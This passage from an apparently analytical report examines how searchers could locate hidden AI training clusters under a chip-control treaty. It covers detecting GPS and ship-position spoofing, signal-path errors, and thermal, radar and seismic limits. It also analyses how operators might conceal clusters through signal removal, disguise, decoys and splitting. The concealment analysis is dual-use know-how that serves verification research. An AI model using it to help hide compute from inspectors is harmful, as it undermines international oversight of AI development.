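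A false time can distort a location estimate as much as a false sensor position. Grid sensors rely on GPS time, so shifting one sensor's clock by a tenth of a second could change a calculated difference in distance by about 50 km.

Measurements beyond the minimum needed to calculate a position expose some of these attacks. Aircraft navigation receivers use these extra measurements in a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) describes its two main forms. One tests whether the measurements disagree with the calculated position by more than their normal errors. The other recalculates the position several times, leaving out different measurements each time, and compares the results.

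Suppose four stations at (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10) measure their ranges to a source at (3, 4), but spoofing makes the last station report its position as (13, 10). The four range circles, drawn around the reported positions, no longer meet at one point. The remaining three circles meet, at (3, 4), only if the searchers leave out the spoofed station. With only three stations, the searchers could detect the error but not tell which station's position was false.

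This check fails if an adversary spoofs all four stations to appear 3 km east of their true positions. The circles then meet at (6, 4), with no disagreement. Spoofing from a single crude transmitter is easier to detect, because every receiver that locks on to it calculates nearly the same position, even if the receivers are kilometres apart.

Searchers can also examine the signals. Real satellite signals arrive from all over the sky, so turning the antenna strengthens some and weakens others, whereas false signals from one transmitter would rise and fall together. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) uses this difference as a test that needs no special hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests authenticated services such as Europe's Galileo, whose navigation messages carry a digital signature.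 A moving sensor can compare the position it calculates from satellite signals with its speed and steering, although *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites studies in which careful attacks evaded this check by imitating plausible motion. For a fixed station, the simplest defence is to survey its position once and ignore later changes, though false signals can still mislead its clock.

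An operator who spoofed sensors near a hidden cluster could also draw attention to the area. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) presents a way to locate a spoofing transmitter from a single satellite pass.

### False reports

An operator can report a false position without interfering with a satellite navigation receiver. Ships do this with the automatic identification system, a radio broadcast meant to prevent collisions. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) found both kinds of false position in the track of one tanker, the *Skipper*. On 5 July 2025, outside interference with satellite navigation made its reported position jump to an Iranian oil terminal and circle there for about half an hour. A few hours later the crew probably began broadcasting a false track, which lasted until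 9 July. A radar satellite passed over on 6 July and detected no ship at the reported position, although the *Skipper* is 333 metres long.

From late October to early December the tanker reported that it was off Guyana, but a photograph showed it at an oil terminal in Venezuela on 18 November. The radar image had shown only that the tanker was not at its reported position, so finding it required separate sightings.

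Some forgeries are easier to spot. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* mentions ships that appeared to cross Antarctica and circle in the Utah desert. Engadget reported that researchers had found more than 100 faked warship positions since August 2020. The false positions came only from receivers on shore, while satellites showed the ships' real positions. In both investigations, the useful check came from a source independent of the forged report.

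AI chips are harder to check this way because a satellite cannot see inside a building. GPS is also of little help, since its signals often fail to get through data center walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. A chip's response times to distant servers are a better test, provided nobody has copied its secret key. To avoid relying on keys, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by characteristics of its hardware. In small tests, this method correctly re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips. Fingerprinting would not help if an adversary controlled the servers that measure response times, which Avellar and Grunewald also consider possible.

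*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, recommends combining response times with physical inspections. It also calls for a single body to keep a record of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. Without such a record, knowing a chip's true location may not reveal a violation.

Inspectors can be deceived too. According to the US indictment in the Supermicro case, the accused put serial-number stickers on dummy servers that stood in for machines already shipped to China, and one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment actually runs.

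They also suggest recalling chips at random. The regulator would choose serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips, for example to the nearest American embassy. If a tenth of an owner's chips were missing, a recall of 20 would include at least one of them about 88 per cent of the time. A forged location report would not satisfy the recall, but the owner might send a replica or another chip with a copied serial number, so embassy staff would have to test what arrived. A chip that never arrived would be good evidence of smuggling, but would not show where the smugglers had taken it.

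## Blocked and bent signal paths

A signal may not travel straight to a station, even when searchers know exactly where the station is. A ridge, a layer of cloud or 50 metres of rock can block the signal, delay it or make it emerge somewhere else, without anyone trying to hide anything.

If an obstacle blocks the signal completely, the station records nothing, and the searchers know that its reading is missing. The other stations still give a correct fix, with a somewhat wider error. If the signal reaches the station by a longer route, the station records a range that looks normal but is too long. This shifts the fix without increasing its calculated error.

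### Late arrivals

A signal that travels around an obstacle arrives later than one that travels straight, so a station that calculates distance from travel time overestimates the range. *Maximum correntropy criterion for robust TOA-based localization in NLOS environments* (2020) describes this effect as a positive bias. These errors do not cancel out, because a detour always lengthens the path.

*First path component power based NLOS mitigation in UWB positioning system* (2024) measured the bias in short-range radio signals by comparing their travel times with those expected for straight paths. Signals arrived an average of 0.49 nanoseconds late past ordinary obstructions and 1.92 nanoseconds late past severe ones, which adds 15 and 58 centimetres to the estimated range. Individual readings varied by more than these averages, and some were early, because the devices' timing also shifts with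 signal strength. Mobile phone networks have this bias too, and *Probabilistic Time of Arrival Localization* (2019) reports that their combined timing errors are larger than simulations predict and do not shrink with repeated trials.

The size of the bias depends on the detour. If a signal has to pass a point a distance h to one side of a straight path of length L, halfway along, the extra distance is

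2√((L/2)² + h²) − L

A small detour can cause a large error in a bearing while barely affecting a range. If a signal on a 20 km path detours 500 metres to one side, it travels only 25 metres further, but it arrives from a direction about 3 degrees off, so the bearing line misses the source by 1 km. For the range to be 3 km too long, the signal would have to pass 5.7 km to one side, for example around the end of a mountain ridge.

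### One range that is 3 km too long

Suppose four stations surround a source at (20, 15), with coordinates in kilometres. Station A is at (0, 15), B at (20, 0), C at (36, 27) and D at (8, 31). Their true ranges to the source are 20, 15, 20 and 20 km, and each station's typical error is 100 metres. This is a good layout, with a dilution of precision of 1, so the fix should be accurate to about 100 metres.

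If a ridge completely blocks the signal to A, the expected error of the fix rises to about 122 metres. If the signal reaches A round the end of the ridge, A measures a distance of 23 km instead of 20 km. Least squares then puts the source at (21.5, 14.9), which is 1.5 km from its true position, but the formula still gives an expected error of 100 metres.

The fault shows up in the residuals, the differences between the measured ranges and those that fit the calculated position. With errors of 100 metres, a residual above 300 metres should be rare, but here the largest is 1.5 km. Searchers can find the faulty station as they would a spoofed one, by leaving out each station in turn. The table assumes that the other three ranges are exact.

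| Station left out | Calculated position | Distance from the source | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (21.5, 14.9) | 1.5 km | 1.5 km |
| A | (20.0, 15.0) | 0 km | 0 km |
| B | (21.5, 15.0) | 1.5 km | 1.5 km |
| C | (22.2, 15.6) | 2.3 km | 1.0 km |
| D | (22.3, 14.0) | 2.5 km | 1.1 km |

Only leaving out A makes the other stations agree, so A is at fault.

With just A, B and C, the searchers would get the position in the last row. The residual of 1.1 km would show that there was a fault but not which station caused it, because dropping any one station leaves two circles that fit perfectly. With just A and B, they would see no fault, because the circles cross with no residual at (23.0, 14.7), 3 km from the source. So in the plane, with plain ranges, it takes three stations to detect a fault and four to identify the station responsible. Satellite navigation receivers need five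 and six signals for the same tasks, because they also have to calculate their height and clock error.

The test relies on most paths being clear. If ridges delay the signals to two of the four stations, leaving out one station usually does not remove the disagreement. If the same obstacle delays every signal equally, there may be almost no disagreement. Suppose three stations stand along 100 km of border, the source is 300 km inland, and mountains add 3 km to each measured distance. The estimated position moves about 3 km further inland, and the circles still agree to within about 40 metres. Using differences in arrival time would avoid this error, because equal delays cancel out, but it would not remove the effect of a delay at only one station.

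Discarding late signals is the older remedy. Duggal, Buehrer and colleagues (2026), in *A New Location Estimator for Mixed LOS & NLOS scenarios*, review later work showing that a late signal still carries information if the searchers know how large such delays usually are. Their own method calculates the detour for radio signals that bend round the edge of a building or window. If the station is a distance a from the edge, the source is b beyond it, and the two are s apart measured along the edge, the path length is

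√((a + b)² + s²)

This is the length a straight path would have if both halves of the bent path were unfolded into a flat plane. Searchers can then replace each station in the calculation with an imaginary one that has a clear view, and use ordinary circles again. But they have to know which edge the signal passed. That is easier for rescuers looking for a colleague in a building they can see than for analysts listening across a mountain range.

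### Cloud and darkness

Cloud blocks both visible light and the infrared that thermal satellites use. Darkness stops only visible images. A measurement lost to either does little harm if the searchers record it as missing. Suppose a thermal satellite has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a cluster on each clear pass, independently of the other passes. After ten clear passes, the chance that it has missed the cluster every time is about 0.1 per cent. If seven of the ten passes were cloudy, the chance is 12.5 per cent. An analyst who records the cloudy passes as "nothing found" will be far too confident that the area is empty.

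Thin, high cloud can bias satellite heat measurements. It lets through part of the ground's radiation and adds its own, which is weaker because the cloud is cold. If 70 per cent gets through, a row of chillers 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings looks only about 7 degrees warmer. The chillers still appear in the right place, but the site may fall below the threshold for a closer look.

Radar satellites avoid both problems because they emit their own microwaves, which pass through cloud. They record shape and surface texture instead of heat, so a radar image can show a row of chillers but not whether they are warm.

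Late echoes also distort radar images. Imaging software treats every echo as having come straight back from the surface, so an echo that has travelled down a tunnel and back appears as a smear. Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999), in *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, a study for the Pentagon's research agency, proposed exploiting this with a program that repeats the image calculation for a range of assumed tunnel depths. The smear sharpens into a bright spot when the assumed depth is right. The method worked in a simple simulation, and they recommended trying it on real radar data.

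Radar can find some tunnels by detecting that the ground above them has sunk. Happer and colleagues cite a British tunnel 4.25 metres wide and 13.4 metres down in clay, where the surface had sunk by 2.2 centimetres after 23 days and 8 centimetres after 504 days. Comparing two radar images taken months apart can reveal movements of this size. But their examples are shallow tunnels in soil, and a hall cut deep into solid rock would disturb the surface much less.

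### Rock

Rock conducts heat so slowly that a deep site may never warm the ground above it. The time for heat to spread through a depth L is of the order of

t ≈ L² / κ

where κ is the thermal diffusivity, the rock's ability to conduct heat divided by its ability to store it. For typical rock, κ is about one square millimetre per second. Heat then takes about seven weeks to get through 2 metres, three years to get through 10 metres and 80 years to get through 50 metres. These are rough figures. The Groundwater Project's *Diffusion Equation*, which applies the same mathematics to water pressure, gives half this time for the peak of a single pulse to arrive.

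Even after 80 years, there would be little heat to see at the surface. If the walls of a hall 50 metres underground were 20 degrees warmer than the surface, the rock would conduct about 1 watt to each square metre of ground above, compared with about 1,000 watts from full sunlight.

A thermal camera can also sometimes detect a shallow tunnel because the ground above an empty space stores less heat, so it warms and cools differently over the day and the year. Zeiler, Howard and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing deep cavity detection using orthogonal measurement techniques*, tested this on the Burro Schmidt Tunnel, an old tunnel in California with up to about 60 metres of rock above it. Samples of the bedrock had thermal diffusivities of 0.54 and 0.86 square millimetres per second, at which heat would take 90 to 150 years to cross 50 metres. Their model predicted that an aircraft could detect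 the tunnel only where the cover was 2 to 4 or 7 to 8 metres thick.

An early flight seemed to show part of the tunnel near its south entrance, although the camera was vibrating and it had rained the evening before. In the project's final report, which has the same title, Howard, Wright and Howard concluded that the images were not good enough to trace the tunnel, even with a map of it. The aircraft had flown at the wrong times for the best contrast, and the sensors were noisier than expected. Better timing might improve the results, so this is weak evidence against the method for shallow tunnels, but it gives no reason to expect the method to work at 50 metres.

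A working cluster still has to release its heat somewhere. Lefdal, an openly advertised data center in Norway, occupies a former mine 700 metres inside a mountain. According to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), customers use 80 megawatts there, a 132-kilovolt connection helps supply the power, and the exterior blends into the rock face. Pumps bring in 8-degree fjord water, according to Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month*. If the water warms by 10 degrees, nearly 2 cubic metres a second have to flow through the heat exchangers. A searcher should therefore look for Lefdal's heat in the water rather than on the mountain's surface.

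Happer and colleagues suggest finding underground sites by looking for their openings and connections, such as air vents, generator exhausts, tunnel entrances, water pipes and power lines. They describe airborne magnetic sensors that can detect power lines up to 40 km away and trace cables buried as deep as 100 metres.

Hot air from a vent bends light, which makes the scene behind it shimmer. By one formula, an observer 3 km from a vent, looking past it at a hillside 7 km further on, could see the hillside shift by tens of times the smallest angle that a 6-centimetre lens can resolve. A satellite is unlikely to detect this, because the ground is only a few metres behind the rising air and so barely appears to move.

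Koopmanschap and Barten consider vibration sensing especially helpful for underground sites. Vibrations travel through rock, but not far at the frequencies that give a precise position. Happer and colleagues estimate that for machinery vibrating at up to 250 hertz, sensors must be within 200 to 600 metres in solid rock and 20 to 60 metres in soil.

Soil also delays the signal, because vibrations travel through it at only about 500 metres per second, compared with about 5,000 in solid rock. If the last 20 metres of the path are soil, the wave takes 0.04 seconds to cross them, enough time to travel 200 metres through rock. A calculation that assumes solid rock all the way therefore overestimates the range by 180 metres. Using differences in arrival time cancels this error if the soil is equally thick under every sensor, but soil on a valley floor is rarely that even. Happer and colleagues advise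 surrounding the source with many more than the minimum of three sensors, because analysts need the extra sensors to begin correcting for these variations. In practice, this means placing sensors on top of the site.

Signals sent down from the surface can also miss tunnels. ASNT's *ORNL researchers detect tunnels sending sound upward* reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory detected a tunnel on its own campus by transmitting sound upwards from boreholes. The method may help a railway company check the ground under its tracks, but a foreign state could hardly drill boreholes around a suspected cluster.

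### Seawater

Water removes heat from a site much faster than rock does, but it also dilutes it. Teague and colleagues calculated whether a satellite could detect the warmth of a cluster drawing 150 to 200 megawatts on the seabed about 35 metres down. Their calculation amounts to

ΔT = P / (C × v × w × h)

where P is the heat released, C the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, v the speed of the current, w the width of the cluster and h the depth of water through which the heat mixes. A faster current brings more water past the cluster, so each cubic metre warms less.

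They compared the result with natural variations in surface temperature, which are about 0.3 to 0.5 degrees either way in the steadier ocean basins. They then calculated the slowest current that would keep the warming down to 0.3 degrees, using values that make a cluster easy to detect: 200 megawatts, a width of only 100 metres and mixing through only the top 10 metres. That current was 0.17 metres per second, and coastal currents are usually well above that. At 0.5 metres per second, the same formula gives a warming of 0.1 degrees.

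For calm water, Teague and colleagues chose values that make detection difficult: 150 megawatts, a cluster 300 metres wide, and heat mixing through the full 35-metre depth. With a current of only 0.005 metres per second, the water still warms by 0.68 degrees. In summer, when a warm surface layer may limit mixing to 10 metres, the warming rises to about 2.4 degrees. They conclude that satellites are unlikely to detect such a cluster off most open coasts, but that heat could reveal one in a lake, a cove or a sheltered inlet.

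The formula assumes the heat spreads evenly and leaves out how it reaches the surface. In summer, heat released at 35 metres may stay below the warm layer, which would make the cluster harder to find than the calculation suggests. But natural variations are temporary while a cluster releases heat constantly, so averaging many images might reveal a warming of less than 0.3 degrees. Cloud and Landsat's 100-metre pixels would limit how well this works.

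Teague and colleagues cite a study that used satellites to track warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 megawatts up to 100 km from its outfall. But a plant of that size releases roughly 60 times as much waste heat as a 200-megawatt cluster, and this one discharged it at a single point on the sea surface.

Optical satellites cannot detect a pod 30 to 35 metres down either, because sunlight fades too quickly in seawater, and radar satellites get almost no echo from a submerged object. The estimates for transformer hum suggest that sound carries better through water. The cluster needs a power cable from the shore, so its most visible part may be a substation on land.

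### A good fix on the wrong place

Rock and water often block a cluster's signals, so searchers can detect it only at an outlet or along a supply line. This is a harder problem than a late signal because the residual test does not detect it. If four stations all measure their distance to an exhaust vent, their circles meet at the vent and locate it accurately, even though the chips are somewhere else.

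A data center can be hundreds of metres from where its signals appear. At Lefdal, the data center is 700 metres inside the mountain. At Rjukan, also in Norway, the company Green Mountain pipes waste heat from its data center to a trout farm 800 metres away, according to Datacenter Forum. BeBeez reports that the first phase can carry 1.75 megawatts, so a thermal camera might detect the warm fish tanks rather than the computers that heat them.

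Searchers therefore have to add this distance to the error in the vent's measured position. If they locate a vent to within 100 metres but the chips could be up to 1 km from it in any direction, the search area grows a hundredfold, from about 0.03 to 3 square kilometres. A plan of the old mine or a trace of the power cable from the other side of the mountain might reduce that area, but more measurements of the vent would not.

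Treating several outlets as a single point can make the location estimate worse. Suppose one sensor detects a vent on a hilltop, another detects warm water in a bay 2 km away, and a third detects a power line entering a tunnel between them. If analysts fit one point to all three observations, least squares will put the cluster somewhere in the middle, where there may be only rock. The residuals will be large, and the analysts may discard a valid observation as faulty. They would do better to locate each outlet separately and then consider what could connect them.

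An inspector with access rights can start at any of the outlets and follow the pipes or cables inside. A state planning an attack may not need to know where the chips are, since Happer and colleagues consider an underground site's ducts, entrances and power lines to be vulnerable themselves.

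## Deliberate concealment

Unlike cloud and rock, which block signals regardless of who is searching, an operator who wants to hide a cluster can learn which signals searchers rely on and interfere with those. Averaging repeated measurements does not remove errors the operator introduces deliberately.

An operator who knows the search plan can also defeat it. In the earlier example of two provinces, an aircraft that searched only the smaller one had a 38 per cent chance of finding the cluster, assuming a 60 per cent chance that the cluster was there regardless of the search plan. If the operator builds in the larger province to avoid the search, the chance falls to zero. Spreading the flights evenly gives an 18 per cent chance wherever the cluster is, so searchers who expect an informed operator may prefer a plan that covers every area, even if it does worse on average.

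Concealment mainly threatens two of the six premises: that every large cluster emits signals its operator cannot remove, and that there is only one source. An operator can remove signals, disguise the site, build decoys, or divide the cluster among many small sites.

### Removing signals

The first premise holds for heat but not for every other signal. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that an operator could eliminate the little network traffic a training cluster exchanges with the outside world, and could defeat vibration sensors with damping. They therefore did not estimate the smallest site that monitoring either signal could detect. An operator who generates power off the grid also stays out of the utility's records.

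How much this harms a search depends on the rule the searchers use to combine their channels. The table uses the earlier example of 50,000 sites and three independent channels, each of which flags 90 per cent of clusters and 2 per cent of innocent sites. It assumes that when the operator suppresses a signal, the cluster triggers that channel no more often than an innocent site does, and it gives the chance of catching the cluster under each rule.

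| Signals removed | All three flags required | At least two | Any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 97% | 99.9% |
| One | 1.6% | 81% | 99% |
| Two | 0.04% | 4% | 90% |

The three-flag rule fails if the operator removes even one signal. Catching an operator who has removed two requires accepting any one flag, which also flags about 2,940 innocent sites. Visiting those sites would cost $29 million at $10,000 each.

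Removing one signal often creates another. A private power plant avoids drawing power from the grid, for example, but it needs fuel. Baker and colleagues point out that a state hiding a data center under water might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one, and that company's staff could report the project. Going underground or posing as another kind of facility would need less specialised help, but they expect either would still cost more and involve more accomplices than building in the open.

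Teague and colleagues argue that a state would raise suspicion if it closed waters to fishing boats or rejected a treaty clause that allowed underwater surveys. Suppose a state with a hidden seabed cluster would refuse surveys 80% of the time, and a state without one would refuse 20% of the time, perhaps to protect its submarines. A refusal would then multiply the odds of a hidden cluster by four. An exclusion zone with charted boundaries could also help searchers locate the cluster, which a refusal covering the whole coast would not.

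### Disguise

Of the methods of concealment, disguise most weakens the argument for combining observations. That argument assumes there is only one source, but an operator disguises a cluster by placing it among other facilities that give off the same signals. The site's heat and power use remain visible, but every observation supports an innocent explanation. A building that looks like a cold store in a photograph, shows a cold store's all-night activity in a thermal image and draws a steady load is probably a cold store. Another measurement of its power use would only make analysts more confident of that.

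Shared causes of false alarms already make lists of suspects long, and disguise can also lead searchers to drop the right site from the list. In the example with 100 lookalikes, 73 innocent sites trigger all three channels. Suppose the cluster does too, and the searchers look up all 74 sites in business registers to shorten the list. They find a documented purpose for 70, including the disguised cluster, so they investigate only the other four and miss it.

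Documents are weaker evidence when an operator has prepared them. If 95 per cent of innocent sites have a registered business, and a disguised cluster is just as likely to have one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the registration does not change the probability that the site is a disguised cluster.

Inspectors with a right of entry could visit all 74 sites for $740,000. Disguise is therefore a weak defence against a domestic regulator, though it works much better against a foreign rival that can only observe the sites from outside.

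A foreign rival can still check what the supposed business produces. Making a kilogram of aluminium takes about 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a smelter drawing 100 megawatts should produce about 170 tonnes of metal a day. If no metal leaves the site, smelting does not fully explain the power use. Baker and colleagues note that a cryptocurrency mine's output is even easier to check, because anyone can quickly verify the results of its calculations with near-certainty. A cold store is harder to test this way because it produces nothing.

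An operator could run a real business beside the cluster to have some output to show. The site would then use too much power for what it produces, much as a power station with a hidden cluster would burn too much fuel for the electricity it delivers. Searchers need fairly accurate figures for both power use and output to notice this.

Another data center is the closest disguise for a hidden training cluster. If an operator declares a 100-megawatt site and hides another 10 megawatts of chips in a closed room, the extra cooling is well within the error of an estimate from satellite images. Even AI chips have an innocent explanation there. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit declared data centers during construction to check for hidden rooms. They also propose comparing the chips' power use with the work the operator has declared.

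Teague and colleagues consider an ordinary industrial building the easiest place to hide a cluster, because equipment can arrive in normal shipments and staff movements attract no notice. They rank underground sites next, mainly because technicians can reach the hardware more easily than on the seabed. This ranking comes from a brief comparison at the end of a study of underwater sites that did not analyse the other two options in the same detail. They add that a disguised building may be easier to detect after completion than a cluster on the seabed.

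### Decoys

Decoys also violate the assumption that there is a single source. The cluster keeps all its signals and stays on the list of candidates, but the decoys make the list longer. In the earlier example, ten lookalikes lowered the chance that a site with three flags was the cluster from 65 to 9 per cent. Ten equally convincing decoys would have the same effect.

A bearing from a third station can rule out many ghosts, which are false crossings of bearing lines. It would still confirm every decoy, because each decoy is a real source at a real location.

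To pass a test for heat, a decoy imitating a 100-megawatt cluster must use about 100 megawatts, which would cost around $44 million a year at $50 per megawatt-hour. Ten such decoys would cost $440 million a year, compared with about $3 billion for 100,000 H100s. A determined state might accept that expense, but it would have more trouble hiding the extra 1,000 megawatts, which is 5 per cent of the consumption of the 20-gigawatt region used as an example earlier. A cheaper decoy with idle cooling equipment might look real in a photograph, but a thermal image or an electricity meter would expose it.

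Decoys protect a site better against attack than against inspection. Inspectors would need six visits on average to find one cluster among ten decoys. A state planning a missile strike would have to hit all eleven sites or find another way to tell them apart.

Exposing a single decoy also gives searchers strong evidence that its owner is hiding something, because a company has no ordinary reason to run heaters in an empty hall. The owner could avoid this suspicion by using profitable cryptocurrency mines as decoys, since inspectors who visited one would learn only that it was a mine.

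### Splitting the cluster

Distributed training lets an operator train one model across many smaller sites, usually with some loss of efficiency. This makes detection harder because there are many sources, and each may be too small to stand out. Sites below about 10 megawatts are already hard to distinguish in satellite images, even when nobody has tried to hide them. Total heat and power use stay roughly the same, but the operator needs more buildings, deliveries and staff.

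If searchers have a chance d of finding each of n sites, and the results are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

Suppose an operator divides 100,000 H100-equivalents equally among 20 sites. If searchers have a 10 per cent chance of finding each site, they have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the chance for each site is 1 per cent, the chance of finding at least one falls to 18 per cent. So splitting helps the operator only if it makes each site much harder to find.

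Finding one of the 20 sites may be enough for a treaty party, because a single undeclared site is a breach. It would help a saboteur much less, because it would expose only 5 per cent of the computing capacity. Even if searchers had a 50 per cent chance of finding each site, their chance of finding all 20 would be about one in a million.

The sites are unlikely to be fully independent. If they share a design, a method that misses one may miss them all, but a shared supplier or maintenance team may lead searchers from one site to the rest.

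The draft treaty with the 16-chip limit came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the draft already banned secret distributed training, but that an operator whose sites were each below the limit could deny that they worked together. MIRI therefore proposes widening the definition of clusters that operators must register, so that it covers more small ones. Inspectors who found an unregistered site above the new limit would not have to prove that it belonged to a network.

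MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the operator's costs and require five times as many sites. The operator would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

Scher and Thiergart discuss registering every data center above 1 megawatt, a threshold low enough to cover thousands to tens of thousands of buildings. They think governments could set up such a register in less than a year, but they assume strong political will and call their assumptions "very optimistic".

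Searchers would still have to find the small clusters that owners left off the register. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and records of each chip's movements to remain useful even if an operator splits the work across relatively small clusters.

### Construction is the exposed phase

A crew moving a missile can wait until no satellite is overhead, but a cluster is harder to hide because it takes months or years to build and then trains for weeks or months at a time. Epoch AI puts the construction time of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about two years. Colossus 1 reportedly took 122 days, although its owner had been told to expect two years. Meta's training run for Llama 3, described by Teague and colleagues, lasted at least 54 days.

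An operator could stop the chips whenever a satellite passed, but the buildings, substation and cooling equipment would still be there. The chips would also lose working time, and the equipment would need time to cool. If the site used grid power, its load would fall by many megawatts at each pass, which would be more suspicious than a steady load.

The long construction period gives searchers many chances to notice a site, so one that is built quickly is much less likely to arouse suspicion. Suppose searchers get one usable image every two weeks, and each image has a 5 per cent chance of making an analyst suspicious. Over two years they would get 52 images, and the chance that at least one arouses suspicion would be about 93 per cent. Over 122 days they would get about nine images, and the chance would be about 37 per cent.

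Extra images add much less when a site is well disguised, because 52 pictures of something that looks like a paper mill are hardly more informative than one. Archived images help if an informant later names the site, because analysts can go back to the months when its foundations and power supply were visible, as the Federation of American Scientists did for the data center at Ajman.

Teague and colleagues think an underwater cluster would be easier to detect during construction and maintenance than in operation, because the surface work depends on a small industry. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables a large cluster needs. Only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which takes skills similar to those needed to build the cluster's pressure-resistant pods. Satellites can watch the shipyards, and radar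 images can reveal ships that have switched off their identification broadcasts.

This advantage has limits, because a cable laid before monitoring began, or alongside other commercial work, would leave no distinctive trace. Repair visits might still reveal the site. The exposed phase is less revealing on land, where thousands of ordinary firms can put up an industrial building and technicians can come and go by van.

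Construction also involves many people who could reveal the project. About 3,000 workers were at the Abilene site in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 3,000 people reveals it is 95 per cent. The chance falls to 26 per cent for 300 people and 3 per cent for 30.

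The risk of a leak depends on how many people know what the building is for. Workers at a disguised site may believe they are building a cold store. Model developers know more, and Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3. A state could restrict a secret project to a smaller group and keep its members under surveillance. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of engineers needed, though people may still have to build and maintain the site.

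### Would searchers find a concealed cluster?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider a site at the upper end difficult to conceal. They judge that satellites, aircraft and electricity records would each work only partly against a concealed site of 100,000, and would fail against one of 10,000. These ratings are not measured detection rates. Their rough limit of a million untraced chips shows that enough hardware exists for such a site, but not that anyone has built one. They call active concealment "under-investigated" and say the range of what is possible is very uncertain.

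Epoch AI is more confident about the largest sites. It argues that operators can hardly hide a gigawatt-scale data center, because its cooling equipment is large and has to stand outside. It therefore considers the common comparison with the secret Manhattan Project somewhat misleading. The evidence is good for the sites that Epoch AI has examined, but their owners were not trying to hide them. The argument is also weaker for sites that release heat into water, as the data center inside a Norwegian mountain does, and for sites that resemble facilities in another industry with large cooling equipment.

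These two views could both be right if the largest sites are hard to hide but sites a tenth of their size are not. A gigawatt site with recent chips can hold more than a million H100-equivalents, at least ten times the upper end of Koopmanschap and Barten's range.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a 2026 scenario, *Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to account jointly for the world's AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the group expects the two countries to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in giant data centers that would be hard to hide, and customer records would lead to the rest. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives a similar premise, that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centers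 that countries could declare.

In its analysis of covert projects, the group assumes that China begins competently diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that the United States carries out its own part competently. Under those assumptions, the group gives an 80 per cent probability that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without leaving unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the covert share would be 200,000 to 2.8 million.

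The median estimate is 1.5 million, about the size of Colossus 2 today. It ignores the chance that someone finds the project after the diversion. One branch of the scenario assumes a covert project of about 500,000. The group thinks other countries would very likely detect that project, but it is less sure of this. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they say they are still substantially uncertain.

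Past smuggling is a reason to treat the 98.5 per cent figure with caution. Epoch AI's range for the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equals roughly 1.4 to 8 per cent of the world total at the time. Many of these chips may be in data centers that China would declare under an agreement, but the smuggling shows that sales records can fail to account for more than 1.5 per cent of the supply. The same number of chips would be a much smaller share of 200 million chips.

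The group is less worried about a small remainder than Koopmanschap and Barten are, because it measures success differently. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing capacity would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how well the agreement slows the spread of better algorithms. Under a treaty that bans training above a fixed limit, even a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the draft limit in little more than a day.

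Nobody appears to have published a test in which searchers tried to find a deliberately hidden cluster. Intelligence agencies may have run such tests in secret. The published successes all involve sites that their owners announced, or at least did not disguise.

A government could disguise several of its own data centers and ask a team that did not know their locations to search a whole region for them. The region would have to contain ordinary smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines, so that the test measured false alarms as well as misses. Baker and colleagues recommend that companies and intelligence agencies try to defeat proposed verification technology before states depend on it, but the challenges they list concern chips and sensors rather than searches for hidden buildings.

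## What the searches for nuclear tests and hidden nuclear plants show

The search for hidden clusters can be compared with governments' decades of looking for secret nuclear activity. Underground nuclear tests meet most of the conditions for multilateration, and a network of fixed stations can locate them to within a few kilometres. Hidden nuclear plants do not meet those conditions, and the best-known discoveries, at Natanz and Fordow in Iran and Al Kibar in Syria, seem to have relied on informants, stolen information or other secret intelligence as well as satellites.

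### The test-ban monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions. It is not in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it had not done so by November 2025, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. But the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs the International Monitoring System. The planned network has 321 stations, and CTBTO (2025) reports that 301 were in place by 30 June 2025. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* lists them by type:

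| Stations | Number | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground |
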